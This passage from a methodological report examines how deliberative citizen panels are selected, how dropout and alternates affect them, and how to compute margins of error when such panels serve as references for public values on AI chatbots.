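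The simulation assumed that the estimated chances of volunteering were the true ones, so it shows that the method works if the model of volunteering is right. The model did reproduce how often pairs of characteristics occurred in the real pool, which is some evidence for it. But it gives everyone with the same recorded characteristics the same chance of volunteering. If supporters are more likely to volunteer than other people with those characteristics, the model misses this, as a quota would.

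### Equal chances, honest answers and a visible draw

Organisers often have to rely on what volunteers report about their own education or opinions, so a selection method that strongly favours rare kinds of volunteer can reward people for lying about these traits. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) constructs a pool in which this happens, and the same problem arises in a version of that pool with chatbot users.

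Suppose a panel of 20 must be half graduates and half non-graduates, and also half chatbot users and half non-users. Each graduate user counts as both a graduate and a user, so the panel needs a non-graduate non-user to balance each one. If the pool of 100 people contains 49 graduate users but only one non-graduate non-user, a valid panel can include at most one of the 49.

LEXIMIN raises their chances as far as it can by putting the lone non-graduate non-user on every panel. An alternative method, which Baharav and Flanigan call Minimax, keeps the highest chance in the pool as low as possible:

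| Volunteers | Number in pool | Chance under LEXIMIN | Chance under Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate, user | 49 | 2% | 0.8% |
| Non-graduate, non-user | 1 | 100% | 38% |
| Graduate, non-user | 25 | 36% | 38% |
| Non-graduate, user | 25 | 36% | 38% |

A graduate user who guessed the pool's makeup could pretend to be a non-graduate who had never tried a chatbot. Under LEXIMIN, the lie would raise their chance of selection from 2% to 100%. Under Minimax, their chance would rise only to 37%. However, Minimax gives honest graduate users an even smaller chance than LEXIMIN does, and in real pools it often gives many people no chance at all.

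Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which minimises

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance.

They tried it on nine real pools. In seven, the lowest and highest chances of selection were both within 10% of the best that any method could achieve. LEXIMIN did equally well in four of the nine, but in one pool its highest chance was 3.5 times as high as necessary. The conflict can be severe, but in most of these pools a lottery could largely avoid it.

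Volunteers and the public also have to believe that the draw was random. Most people can't check a complicated computation, and they might suspect an organiser of rerunning the program until it produced a convenient panel. Flanigan et al. (2021), in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, study a remedy in which organisers publish a fixed number of panels in advance, each equally likely to be drawn. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers prepared 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999 and drew three digits from lottery machines in a live broadcast. Volunteers could look up how many of the panels they were on, so a person on 83 of them knew their chance of selection was 8.3%.

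Rounding the odds to fit a list of 1,000 panels makes volunteers' chances of selection slightly less equal in principle, but Baharav and Flanigan found little or no loss in their nine pools. A visible draw proves only that organisers chose fairly from the list, not that the volunteers told the truth or that the quotas were sensible.

*Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) offers a method that is easier to explain. It gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of selection, as if organisers drew 100 names at random from the pool and redrew all 100 until a panel met the quotas. Redrawing would take far too long, so the algorithm reaches the same result by counting the valid panels efficiently. It worked for 78 of 86 real lotteries.

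The method gives volunteers less equal chances than LEXIMIN, although a second version can target LEXIMIN's chances. But the method spreads the draw over many more panels. LEXIMIN uses relatively few, so certain volunteers may almost always or never appear together. De Azevedo and Gölz tested this by leaving out all the quotas for one characteristic, such as age, and checking whether the panels still satisfied them. Their panels did so more often than LEXIMIN's. This is useful for a value reference because opinions may depend on characteristics that have no quota.

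### Combinations of characteristics

Quotas that apply to one characteristic at a time do not guarantee a balanced mix of combinations. If a panel of 40 must have 20 women, 20 men, 20 younger people and 20 older people, then 20 younger men and 20 older women would meet every quota, but the panel would have no younger women or older men.

In Spada and Peixoto's example, age, income, education and location each divide the population into five equal groups and gender divides it into two, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 combinations. If all the combinations are equally common, a proportional sample needs 1,250 people to include one person from each. The 393 US participants in the Meta forum could have covered less than a third of these combinations.

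Small minorities raise the required sample size further. If ethnicity replaces one of the five-way characteristics and the smallest group makes up a tenth of the population, the sample has to be ten times as large as the other characteristics alone require. That gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 10 × 2 = 2,500 people, or 25,000 if the smallest group makes up 1%. Even then, one person per combination would be far too few to estimate what people in that combination think.

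According to Spada and Peixoto, firms that recruit panels often recommend two or three "hard" targets and "soft" targets for everything else. They fill each combination of the hard targets separately. Five age groups, five levels of education and two genders make 50 combinations, so a panel of 50 has room for just one person from each. The soft targets only roughly balance the remaining characteristics and may introduce some bias.

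How much the missing combinations matter depends on the question. If younger people are 10 points more favourable to a proposal than older people, women are 10 points more favourable than men, and the two effects add up, the panel without young women still gives the right average. The average is wrong when the sum of the age and gender effects doesn't predict young women's views. The sum is probably a fair approximation for many questions, but a researcher who wants to compare a model with young women in particular needs a sample designed for that.

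### Whether to set a quota for opinions

The most direct way to correct a panel with too many supporters is to set a quota for support. In the second version of the education example, requiring that half the members agree with the proposal at the start would bring initial support from 61% back to 50%. The case for a quota is strongest where opinion is known to affect who volunteers, as in Luxembourg's climate assembly and the Austrian council on wealth.

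An opinion quota has to match the spread of opinion in the population, however, and a census doesn't record that. Organisers have to ask a good sample of the population the same question they ask potential panel members, and the answers must still hold when the panel meets, which is a demanding condition for a new technology. Opinions are also easier to misreport than age or address, so a group that wanted to influence the panel could misstate its members' views without anyone being able to prove it.

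There may also be too few volunteers on one side of an issue. Climate Assembly UK recorded how concerned each volunteer was about climate change. A proportional panel of 110 would have needed 6.5 people who were "not at all concerned", but the pool had only four. When Flanigan and colleagues simulated 1,000 similar pools for their 2020 study, 754 had fewer than the six unconcerned people the quota required. The remedy is to send many more invitations. They had to consider pools drawn from 600,000 invited people instead of 60,000. Even then, the few unconcerned people who are willing to spend several weekends discussing the climate may not be typical of unconcerned people who are unwilling.

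A deliberative poll asks about many proposals, and a quota on one opinion will correct the panel's balance on the others only if the opinions are related. Party support or past vote is often a better choice, because party loyalties are connected with views on many subjects. Election results provide a target for past votes, although people do not always remember accurately how they voted. If party loyalties are only weakly connected with views on chatbots, as they may be, a question about trust in technology companies might work better. Spada and Peixoto point out that every such choice raises the question of who should make it. An organiser who chooses which social divisions matter has some influence over what the panel will regard as a balanced discussion.

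On balance, an opinion quota is worth having when a reliable population survey exists and the pool is large enough to fill it. The quota should concern a broad attitude and allow some deviation above or below the target. But because it forces the panel's initial opinion to match the population's, organisers can no longer use that match to check whether recruitment was unbiased.

### How imbalance affects legitimacy

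A panel's make-up can also affect whether outsiders accept its verdict. Spada and Peixoto cite an experiment by the political scientist Germann as a warning against exaggerated claims of representativeness. In late 2022, 1,308 Irish adults read about a proposal for a universal basic income of €200 a week. They then learned that parliament had decided against their own view, either without advice from a mini-public or after one had recommended the same decision.

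The descriptions of the mini-public varied at random. In one version, it closely mirrored the population. In the others, it over-represented either graduates or people who disagreed with the respondent, by 5 or 20 percentage points. Compared with a decision by parliament alone, a mini-public that closely mirrored the population raised both the perceived fairness of the process and willingness to accept the decision by about 0.6 standard deviations.

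This gain fell by about half when opponents of the respondent's view were over-represented by 5 points, and disappeared at 20 points. Over-representing graduates by 5 points also halved the gain in perceived fairness and cut the gain in acceptance by more than two thirds. Graduates objected to this as much as other people did. Germann concludes that organisers should always set quotas for views on the policy at issue.

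Respondents were judging an imaginary process and were told the exact size of the imbalance, which people rarely know outside an experiment. Their reactions are also a poor guide to how far an imbalance distorts a verdict. In the education example, an excess of 5 points in graduates would raise measured support by only 0.05 × 40, or 2 points. If a fair lottery drew 100 people without quotas from a population that is half graduates, the share of graduates would be off by 5 points or more in over a third of draws. An education quota easily prevents such misses, so it may do more for a panel's public standing than for the accuracy of its verdict.

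## No-shows, dropouts and members who stay silent

The group that gives the verdict is usually smaller than the group chosen by lot. A chosen member may never appear, may leave partway through, or may attend but skip the final survey. All three count as dropout because the member's verdict is lost. Members who stay silent throughout the event do give a verdict, but the others never hear their reasons.

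Published figures often combine these losses into one number. Of the 968 people invited to the Meta forum in the United States, 575 are missing from the final results. They could include people who never logged in, left during the discussions, or stayed to the end but did not answer the last questions, and the total does not show how many there were of each. The difference matters because people who leave halfway, unlike those who never came, have already influenced the others in their group.

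### Attendance after selection

Many people who agree to take part do not come. Of those selected for Belgium's G1000, 70% turned up, compared with 63% for British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform and 52% for the Dutch Civic Forum on the same subject. These losses add to the refusals. Since 3% of the people the G1000 contacted accepted, about 2.1% attended (0.03 × 0.70).

Attendance rates are as hard to compare as acceptance rates, because "selected" can refer to different steps. In British Columbia, the organisers invited volunteers to information meetings and drew the assembly's members from those who came. An absence from one of these meetings shrinks the pool but leaves no seat empty, so the 63% may be of little use for estimating dropout from the assembly itself.

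### Who drops out

The best data on dropout come from *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, in which Assos and colleagues compare 25 assemblies, three in the United States and 22 in Canada. Dropout was disproportionately high among young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people without permanent housing and people with the least education. The pattern was largely the same in both countries, although different organisations ran the assemblies.

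Assos and colleagues suggest that most people who drop out do so because of sudden obstacles, such as illness, a cancelled babysitter or an unexpected shift at work, and that people with less money find these harder to overcome. This is plausible, but the data only record who left and don't include their reasons.

The categories are also rough. "Young" means under 35 in the American data and under about 30 in the Canadian data. Some Canadian assemblies did not ask about income, so the researchers inferred it from how often people flew. In two of the American assemblies, a fairly large number of people declined or did not reply when they learned they had been selected. The researchers left these people out when they estimated the chance of dropping out, because a fault in recruitment might have caused the problem.

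Education is a particular problem because the pool usually contains few people with little schooling who could replace those who leave.

### How much dropout moves a verdict

Suppose a panel of 150 has 40 young members, of whom 25% leave, and 110 others, of whom 10% leave. Suppose also that 70% of the young members and 45% of the others agree with a proposal, and that within each group those who leave hold the same views as those who stay.

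| Group | Chosen | In favour | Leave | Remain | In favour among those who remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 40 | 28 | 10 | 30 | 21 |
| Others | 110 | 49.5 | 11 | 99 | 44.6 |
| All | 150 | 77.5 (51.7%) | 21 | 129 | 65.6 (50.8%) |

Uneven dropout can easily make a panel miss a quota without changing the result much. Here, young members leave at two and a half times the rate of the others, which reduces their share of the panel from 26.7% to 23.3%. Because support differs by 25 points between the two groups, this 3.4-point loss lowers the panel's overall support by about 0.9 points.

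The danger is greater when people leave because of their views. Suppose each age group loses as many people as before, but opponents of the proposal are twice as likely to leave as supporters of the same age. Support among those who remain is then 75.4% for the young and 46.8% for the others, or 53.4% overall.

The organisers could replace the leavers with 10 young people and 11 others whose support levels match those of the original groups (70% and 45%). The panel would again have the right number of young members, but support would rise to 53.9%, further from the correct 51.7% than before. Losing young people had partly offset the effect of losing opponents, and the replacements corrected only the age balance. In the extreme case where all 21 leavers were opponents, support among the remaining members would be 60.1%.

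Members' opinions could affect whether they drop out. They might leave because they are outnumbered, or because they conclude that the organisers have already decided the outcome. On a technology company's panel about chatbots, people who distrust such companies might be the first to leave. Replacing them with people from the same demographic groups cannot correct for this. In a deliberative poll, researchers can at least compare the leavers' answers to the first survey with those of the people who stayed.

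### Choosing alternates

Organisers have to arrange replacements before they know who will be missing, because many people drop out just before the first day or fail to appear. Some organisers select a duplicate panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others start with a larger panel that includes extra members from groups in which they expect dropouts.

A list of alternates with the same proportions as the panel has the wrong mix of people, because young members drop out at a higher rate. For the panel of 150, such a list of 30 would contain 8 young people and 22 others. The organisers should expect to lose 10 young members and 11 others, so they would typically run out of young alternates while half of the other alternates were not needed.

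Assos and colleagues propose a method that first uses records of past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. It does this with the same kind of model that the earlier work on Climate Assembly UK used to estimate the chance of volunteering.

The computer then simulates many possible sets of dropouts, because even a panel of 30 has more than a billion possible combinations of missing members, too many to check them all. Each simulation randomly removes members according to their chances of dropping out, so someone with a 25% chance is missing from about a quarter of the simulations. In tests, 300 simulated sets were enough for stable results.

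Finally, the program looks for the list of alternates that best repairs the panel on average across these simulations. For each simulated set of dropouts, it picks the most useful people from the list, with no more replacements than vacancies. It then adds up how far each group still is from its quota:

number of people below the lower limit or above the upper limit / upper limit.

If a group has a quota of 10 to 12 and only 8 members after the replacements, it adds 2/12, or 0.17, to the score. A panel that meets every quota scores zero.

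This approach can find combinations that a person replacing one member at a time would miss. Suppose a young graduate and an older non-graduate drop out, and the pool contains only young non-graduates and older graduates. Every candidate matches each missing member on one characteristic, so all of them look equally good. Choosing two young non-graduates would leave the panel with one young person too many and one graduate too few, while choosing one candidate of each type would restore the original balance of age and education.

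### How well the alternates worked

Assos and colleagues tested the method on the three American assemblies. In simulations that assumed the estimated dropout chances were correct, a list of alternates half the size of the panel did as well as waiting to see who was missing before choosing from the whole pool. Organisers can't wait in practice, and no list chosen in advance could do better than this. The method also beat both a scaled-down duplicate panel and a simple rule that found a close match for each of the members most likely to leave.

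The results were less clear for the people who actually dropped out. The two simpler approaches usually did worst, but the full method came first in only one assembly. In the other two, a version that assumed every member was equally likely to drop out did better. The estimates had been poor in both, and in one only one person had dropped out, so there was little to repair.

Most of the reliable gain therefore seems to come from considering combinations of characteristics, which organisers can do without records of past dropout. Better records might make the predictions more useful. The researchers had data from 25 assemblies but could use only seven to estimate the chances of dropping out, mainly because the others had recorded different characteristics. They also did not know how far members lived from the venue, which organisers believe is important. Results for four Canadian assemblies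 were similar but less pronounced, partly because those panels had fewer quotas to satisfy.

The method sacrifices some fairness because the program picks alternates without a lottery. It may favour groups whose members rarely drop out, and a volunteer who guessed the selection criteria would have a reason to lie.

### A panel that can afford to lose people

Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, use no alternates and instead select a panel that should have roughly the right size and composition after some members have left. Because the estimated chances of dropping out may be wrong, the organiser sets a limit on the error, such as 15 percentage points for each person, and the method accounts for the most damaging dropout within that limit.

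The calculation works like a game between a selector and an adversary. The selector gives each volunteer a chance of joining the panel, within limits set by the organiser. The adversary responds with the pattern of dropout that would cause the largest miss on any quota, while keeping the expected number of dropouts the same. The selector then adjusts the chances slightly, and the two repeat this for many rounds (1,000 in the experiments). The average of the selector's choices comes close to the best possible answer. A final lottery turns these averaged chances into a panel without changing anyone's chance of selection.

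Gambhir and colleagues tried this on six Australian assemblies and compared it with the alternates method, which they adapted to choose a whole panel. They tested each method against dropout designed to make it perform badly, with errors of up to 15 points in the estimates. The table gives the average number of members left after dropout.

| Assembly | Target size | Robust panel | Adapted alternates method |
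|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| 2 | 52 | 52.0 | 54.5 |
| 3 | 41 | 40.5 | 45.1 |
| 4 | 50 | 49.2 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 47 | 49.9 | 56.7 |
| 6 | 49 | 62.8 | 67.8 |

The robust panel was closer to the target size in five of the six assemblies, missing it by an average of 3.8 people, compared with 6.6 for the other method. But in the first assembly it was 4.5 people short, while the other method was almost exact. In the sixth, both methods left far too many members. The robust method treats panel size as one more quota, so it will miss the target size if this helps to satisfy the other quotas.

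The effect on the panel's composition was more mixed. When the estimates were badly wrong, the selector's calculated chances came closer to meeting the quotas than the alternates method did. But a real panel needs whole people, and using those chances to select them made the quota misses larger, especially where quotas were small or tight.

Preparing for larger errors than occurred also did more harm than preparing for smaller ones, so an organiser with reasonable estimates should not plan for the worst imaginable case.

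In all six assemblies, the adapted alternates method made some volunteers certain to be selected and gave others no chance. The robust method lets organisers control fairness by keeping everyone's chance within a chosen range, but tight limits can make the panel miss its quotas by more. Removing the limits reduced the worst miss by between 30% and 80% of the quota's upper limit, compared with keeping chances nearly equal.

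### When many people leave for the same reason

The alternates method assumes that members drop out independently. Assos and colleagues defend this on the grounds that members come from a large population and are unlikely to know one another. But a storm, a rail strike, an email that lands in spam folders or a news story that makes the subject unpleasant to discuss can cause many members to drop out at once, even if they are strangers.

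The organisers expect 21 of the panel's 150 members, or 14%, to drop out. If members drop out independently, the number will be between about 13 and 29 in 95% of cases, and a list of alternates can cover that many. Suppose instead that each member has a 10% chance of being absent on an ordinary weekend and a 50% chance in a snowstorm, and that one weekend in ten has a snowstorm. The average is still 14%, but about 75 members will be missing in a storm. A storm that affects only rural areas could remove most of the rural members together with their rural alternates.

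Gambhir and colleagues' theory allows for dropouts that are linked in any way. The full calculation was impractical, however, so their experiments also drew each person's dropout independently. The measured gains therefore don't show how well either method would cope with a snowstorm that keeps many people away at once. For an important event, a spare date or an online option may be more useful than a longer list of alternates.

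### Replacements who missed the earlier sessions

A deliberative poll usually lasts a weekend, so members have little time to drop out between the first session and the last. The risk is greater in longer processes. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (Yuille, Broad and colleagues, 2026) describes a British panel of 40 that met in eight blocks over two years to discuss how the country could use less energy. Its members were chosen by lottery, with quotas for political views and concern about climate change, among other things. The organisers offered IT support and equipment to members who needed it, which removed one practical obstacle to staying.

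Even so, some members left as their circumstances changed, and the organisers recruited seven replacements between the fourth and fifth blocks. They used market research methods to fill the particular gaps, so more than a sixth of the panel had not been chosen in the original lottery.

The replacements had missed nearly a year of meetings on climate science, food, shopping and home heating. They attended a one-day briefing that summarised the earlier discussions and conclusions, and five existing members gave their views of the process. A briefing can't reproduce months of argument. It may also present the panel's earlier conclusions as settled, which could make newcomers more likely to accept them.

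If joining late changed support among the seven replacements by 20 percentage points, the panel's result would shift by 7/40 × 20, or 3.5 points. That would not overturn the 84% support among members for cutting energy demand by at least 37%, but it could reverse a close vote.

The votes also came from different groups. The original members voted on home heating, while the replacements helped decide on transport and the final plan. A researcher who combines these votes into one value reference is treating them as the judgement of a single panel. It would be better to record who attended each session and check whether the later results change when the replacements are left out.

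### Missing votes and later surveys

People can also attend most of a process and still be missing from a result. Yuille and colleagues report that 64% supported ending sales of new gas boilers by 2035 and 25% could "live with" it, while 11% firmly opposed heat pumps. If these are shares of a single vote with one vote each, they cannot come from 40 people, because 4 opponents would be 10% and 5 would be 12.5%. The largest number of voters that fits all three figures is 36. The panel was losing members at that stage, so a few missing votes are not surprising. But a reader who assumed that all 40 had voted would slightly overestimate how much evidence there was.

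Members of a deliberative poll who skip the final survey affect comparisons of opinion shifts, because researchers can calculate a shift only for people who answered both surveys. Suppose support rises by 8 points among the 86% of members who answer the second survey, and would not have changed among the other 14%. The shift for the whole group is then 0.86 × 8, or 6.9 points. A chatbot that moved its users by 6.9 points would have the same effect as the discussion, but would seem to have less influence if researchers compared it with the 8-point shift.

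Follow-up surveys lose more people. The organisers of America in One Room questioned the participants again about a year after the event, to see whether its effects had lasted. The error from people who do not answer such a survey is

share missing × (support among those who answer − support among those who do not).

If a fifth of the participants did not answer and their support was 10 points lower, the follow-up would overstate support by 2 points. The problem is worse for questions about political engagement, because people who have lost interest in politics are probably less likely to fill in a survey about it. The replies will then make the event's effect on engagement seem longer-lasting than it was. A follow-up is useful for checking whether a verdict lasts, but it shouldn't replace the answers that a fuller group gave at the end of the event.

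### Members who say little

Some of the people Jacquet interviewed had turned down their invitations because they felt unqualified or disliked speaking in front of strangers. People with milder forms of these doubts presumably accept, but they may then leave the talking to others and still be recorded as full participants in attendance figures.

The British energy panel had trained facilitators and discussed its topics in groups of up to eight, but participation was still unequal. Yuille and colleagues report that a minority with deeply held objections sometimes dominated the conversation. Only about four of the 40 members firmly opposed heat pumps, which is fewer than one per group on average.

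A large majority still accepted the end of new gas boilers under the right conditions, so the votes did not follow the most vocal members. This is reassuring about that panel, but it doesn't show that the result would have been the same if everyone had spoken equally. Answering the objectors took time away from other concerns, and some members may have had good arguments that nobody heard.

How much silence matters depends on how the panel reaches its verdict. In a deliberative poll, quiet members fill in the same confidential survey as everyone else, so their opinions count equally even if they have not influenced anyone. In a citizens' assembly, the members who speak shape the wording of the recommendations, and a quiet member may only be able to vote for or against what others have written. The energy panel used both individual votes and collective ratings, and recorded dissenting opinions.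 Individual votes are the safer value reference, because a collective rating may mainly reflect the views of the members who spoke.

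## Calculating the margin of error of a verdict

The margin of error is the usual measure of how far chance in the draw might have moved a verdict. It is half the width of a 95% confidence interval. If organisers drew many panels in the same way and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the figure for the whole population. The margin of error leaves out any bias in who took part, which a larger panel does not reduce.

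### A simple random sample

The easiest case to calculate is a panel in which everyone in the population had the same chance of selection and no member influenced another. If a share p of n members is in favour, then

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The number 1.96 comes from the bell curve, where 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The margin is widest when p is one half, so researchers often assume an even split when they want a single margin of error for a whole survey.

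For a mean rating on a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation s of the members' answers replaces √(p(1 − p)):

margin = 1.96 × s/√n.

The standard deviation is highest, at about 5, when half the members answer 0 and the other half answer 10. The table uses a value of 3, which is an assumption.

| Members | Margin for a share, even split | Margin for a mean, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.5 points | 0.93 |
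| 100 | 9.8 points | 0.59 |
| 150 | 8.0 points | 0.48 |
| 393 | 4.9 points | 0.30 |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 0.26 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many members. Population size hardly matters. A panel of 393 has a margin of 4.94 points in a large country and 4.89 in a town of 20,000.

Whether a margin of 4.9 points is a problem depends on the claim. In the Meta forum, 50.7% of US participants agreed that all chatbots should be able to give responses some people might find offensive, provided users are informed. The interval runs from about 46% to 56%, so the result can't establish that a majority of Americans would agree after deliberation. This matters for any test that scores a model against the majority side. But only 32.2% disagreed, and the rest were in the middle or did not know. The variance of the gap between two shares a and b from the same panel is (a + b − (a − b)²)/n. Here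 the gap is 18.5 points with a margin of 8.8, so supporters clearly outnumbered opponents.

A change in opinion also has a margin of error, and the change is significant at the 5% level roughly when it exceeds that margin. Chang and colleagues mark which changes are significant at this level. Among US participants, a rise of 0.29 on one question was significant and a fall of 0.29 on another was not, so the margin for a change in a mean rating must have been about 0.3.

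Subtracting the control group's change adds the control group's own sampling error. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 3 in both groups, the margin for the difference between 393 participants and 238 controls is

1.96 × 3 × √(1/393 + 1/238) = 0.48.

The published tests fit this figure. On the US questions with a 0 to 10 scale, differences of 0.51 or more were statistically significant, while those of up to 0.44 were not. A researcher who compares a chatbot's effect with the panel's shift is therefore using a target that is uncertain by about half a point, and most of the US shifts were smaller than that.

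People who answer "don't know" reduce the sample further, because they have no rating to average. Before the discussions, 23.5% of US participants had no opinion on whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should refuse questions outside its role. The shift could therefore be calculated for only about 300 of the 393.

### Small panels and lopsided votes

The simple formula fails when a small panel is nearly unanimous. If 38 of 40 members are in favour, it gives 95% plus or minus 6.8 points, an interval that extends to an impossible 101.8%. If all 40 are in favour, it gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that a panel of 40 is enough to establish that nobody in the country disagrees.

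The trouble is that the formula estimates the variance from the observed share, and a unanimous panel has no variance. The statistician Edwin Wilson's remedy was to consider each possible true share p in turn and keep those that would make the observed share, p̂, unsurprising:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96, they are

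[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For a vote of 38 out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 83.5% to 98.6%, and for a unanimous panel of 40, from 91.2% to 100%. The interval extends further toward 50% because there is more room for error on that side. For a panel of several hundred with a fairly even vote, the two methods give almost the same answer, so the choice matters mainly for citizens' juries and small subgroups.

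### The cost of weighting

Weighting lets some members count for more than others, and the result then depends more heavily on the chance opinions of a few people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a simple approximation for the loss. If member i has answer yᵢ and weight wᵢ, the weighted mean is Σwᵢyᵢ/Σwᵢ. When the answers are independent and all have variance σ², the variance of this mean is

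σ² × Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)².

An unweighted mean has variance σ²/n. Dividing the first variance by the second gives

design effect = n × Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)².

A design effect is the factor by which a feature of the study multiplies the variance of an estimate, compared with a simple random sample. Dividing the number of members by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect.

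Suppose a panel of 100 has 75 graduates and 25 non-graduates, in a population with equal numbers of each. Each graduate gets a weight of 50/75, or 0.67, and each non-graduate gets 50/25, or 2. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 133.3, so the design effect is 1.33. The weighted panel is as precise as a simple random sample of 75, and its margin of error rises from 9.8 points to 11.3.

NORC publishes the design effects of its surveys. Its January 2026 survey had 1,144 answers, which would give a margin of error of 2.9 points in a simple random sample. The design effect was 1.81, so the margin was 2.9 × √1.81, or 3.9 points, and the effective sample size was 632. A 2023 NORC survey had 3,159 answers and a design effect of 1.76, which gave a margin of 2.31 points.

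NORC's weights vary partly because it follows up with only some of the households that do not reply at first. Each household recruited through follow-up therefore represents about five times as many households as one that joined at once. NORC limits extreme weights and typically aims for a design effect below 2, balancing the gain in precision against the bias that limiting the weights can introduce.

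For the Meta forum, we can calculate a minimum design effect from participants' education. Chang and colleagues report two sets of education figures, apparently from before and after weighting. In Brazil, the share of participants with no more than primary education rises from 7.7% to 21.7%, so each of these 26 people counts as about 2.8 people. The education adjustment alone implies a design effect of at least 1.27. In the United States it implies only 1.02, but YouGov also weighted by age, sex and race there, so the full effect must be larger.

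Kish's formula assumes that weights are unrelated to opinions. If the characteristics used for weighting predict opinions well, the actual loss of precision is smaller, for the same reason that quotas make a panel slightly more precise.

### Members who discussed the question together

Members of the Meta forum talked in small online rooms on a Stanford platform. The platform typically puts 5 to 12 people in a room, assigned at random at the start of a session (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, *Beyond Polarization*, 2026). People in the same room hear the same arguments, so their later answers may be more alike than those of people from different rooms.

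The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this resemblance. Suppose each member's answer is the panel's overall average, plus an effect shared by everyone in the room, plus an individual part. If the total variance is σ², the room effect accounts for ρσ² of it and the individual part for (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over the m people in a room shrinks the individual part but leaves the room effect untouched, so the variance of a room's average is

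ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Averaging over all the rooms divides this variance by the number of rooms. The result is σ²/n, the variance for independent members, multiplied by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten people in a room, even a correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45.

There is good evidence that what is said in a room affects its members' opinions. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements from the transcripts of a 2021 event with 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities, then linked them to survey answers. The more support members of a room expressed for a proposal, the more the room's average opinion moved towards it, even after allowing for initial opinions. The link was stronger where speakers gave better justifications, and it extended weakly to members who had not spoken on the topic.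 The study is observational, so part of the link may exist because people who were already changing their minds spoke in favour.

Evidence on the size of the correlation is harder to find. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls with 372 small groups and 5,736 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation within a group fell by only 0.013 on average. They take this as reassuring evidence that the groups did not force their members into agreement.

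Even a change this small could accompany a correlation large enough to matter for the margin of error. Suppose the standard deviation within groups started at 0.245, a middling value that Luskin and colleagues use as an example, and fell to 0.232 while the spread of the whole panel stayed the same. The variance within groups would then be (0.232/0.245)², or about 90%, of the total, leaving a correlation of about 0.10. The correlation would be lower if the whole panel had also converged, and we cannot tell from the average fall whether it did.

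An organiser who knows which room each participant was in could estimate the correlation directly, provided the rooms were assigned at random, so that they differed only by chance at the start. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, describes a deliberative poll that randomly assigned both participants and moderators to groups of 6 to 13. If opinion is evenly split, chance alone should give the share in favour a standard deviation of 15.8 percentage points across rooms of ten. A correlation of 0.05 would raise this to 19.0, a difference too small to notice without a calculation.

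Reassigning people to different rooms between sessions reduces the combined effect of the rooms on their views. If people stay in one room and it moves them 2 points in the same direction in each of four sessions, they end up 8 points from where they would otherwise be. If they join a different room each time and the four effects are independent, the typical combined effect is 2 × √4, or 4 points. Participants in the 2023 forum joined up to four sessions.

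### Both corrections together

Suppose the 393 US participants talked in groups of ten, with an intraclass correlation of 0.05 and a weighting factor of 1.5. These three inputs are assumptions, although groups of ten are within the platform's normal range and 1.5 lies between the minimum from education and NORC's published values. Multiplying the two design effects, which is an approximation, gives 1.5 × 1.45 = 2.175. This reduces the effective sample size to 393/2.175, or about 181, and raises the margin of error from 4.9 to 7.3 points.

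The correlation is the least certain of the three inputs, so the next table varies it while keeping the others fixed.

| Assumed correlation | Combined design effect | Effective sample size | Margin, even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 262 | 6.1 points |
| 0.01 | 1.64 | 240 | 6.3 points |
| 0.05 | 2.18 | 181 | 7.3 points |
| 0.10 | 2.85 | 138 | 8.3 points |
| 0.20 | 4.20 | 94 | 10.1 points |

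The same calculation can give the panel size needed for a chosen margin of error. A margin of 5 points requires 384 members in a simple random sample, but about 836 with a design effect of 2.175. With that design effect, a verdict by Dahl's thousand citizens would have a margin of 4.6 points. If they had never met, only the weighting factor would apply, and the margin would be 3.8 points.

The same correction applies to significance tests. A standard t-test treats every participant as an independent observation, so it will produce too many significant results if people in the same room shifted their opinions in the same direction.

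### How much another event might differ

Even when calculated with the right correlation, this margin covers only the variation among members and rooms within one event. All 393 members had the same briefing materials and automated moderator, and they heard the expert panels together. If one expert was unusually persuasive, opinion may have shifted in every room. A different expert might have produced another result, but this couldn't be detected from the data because results would still be similar across rooms.

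A control group doesn't solve this problem, because it shows how opinions changed among people who attended no event, not how opinions would have changed at a different event.

The size of the missing part can only be assumed. Let τ be the standard deviation of the results that many events on the same questions would give if each had an unlimited number of members. With a design effect of D, the variance of a single event's result is

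τ² + σ² × D/n.

If τ were 3 percentage points, the margin for the 393 participants would rise from 7.3 points to 9.4. Adding participants would shrink only the second term, so even an event with a million participants would have a margin of 5.9 points. Dividing the same 393 people among five independent events would reduce the margin from 9.4 points to 7.8, if the other inputs stayed the same. This is the arithmetic behind Spada and Peixoto's proposal to average several independent mini-publics.

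The four countries in the Meta forum have different populations, so they can't be treated as four repetitions of one event. Support for human-like chatbots rose by 16 points in Spain, from 37.7% to 53.7%, but fell by 2.3 points in Germany. Spaniards may respond differently from Germans to the same arguments, or the Spanish discussions may have gone differently for reasons specific to that event. To separate these explanations, the organisers would have needed at least two events in the same country.

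### National panels and subgroups

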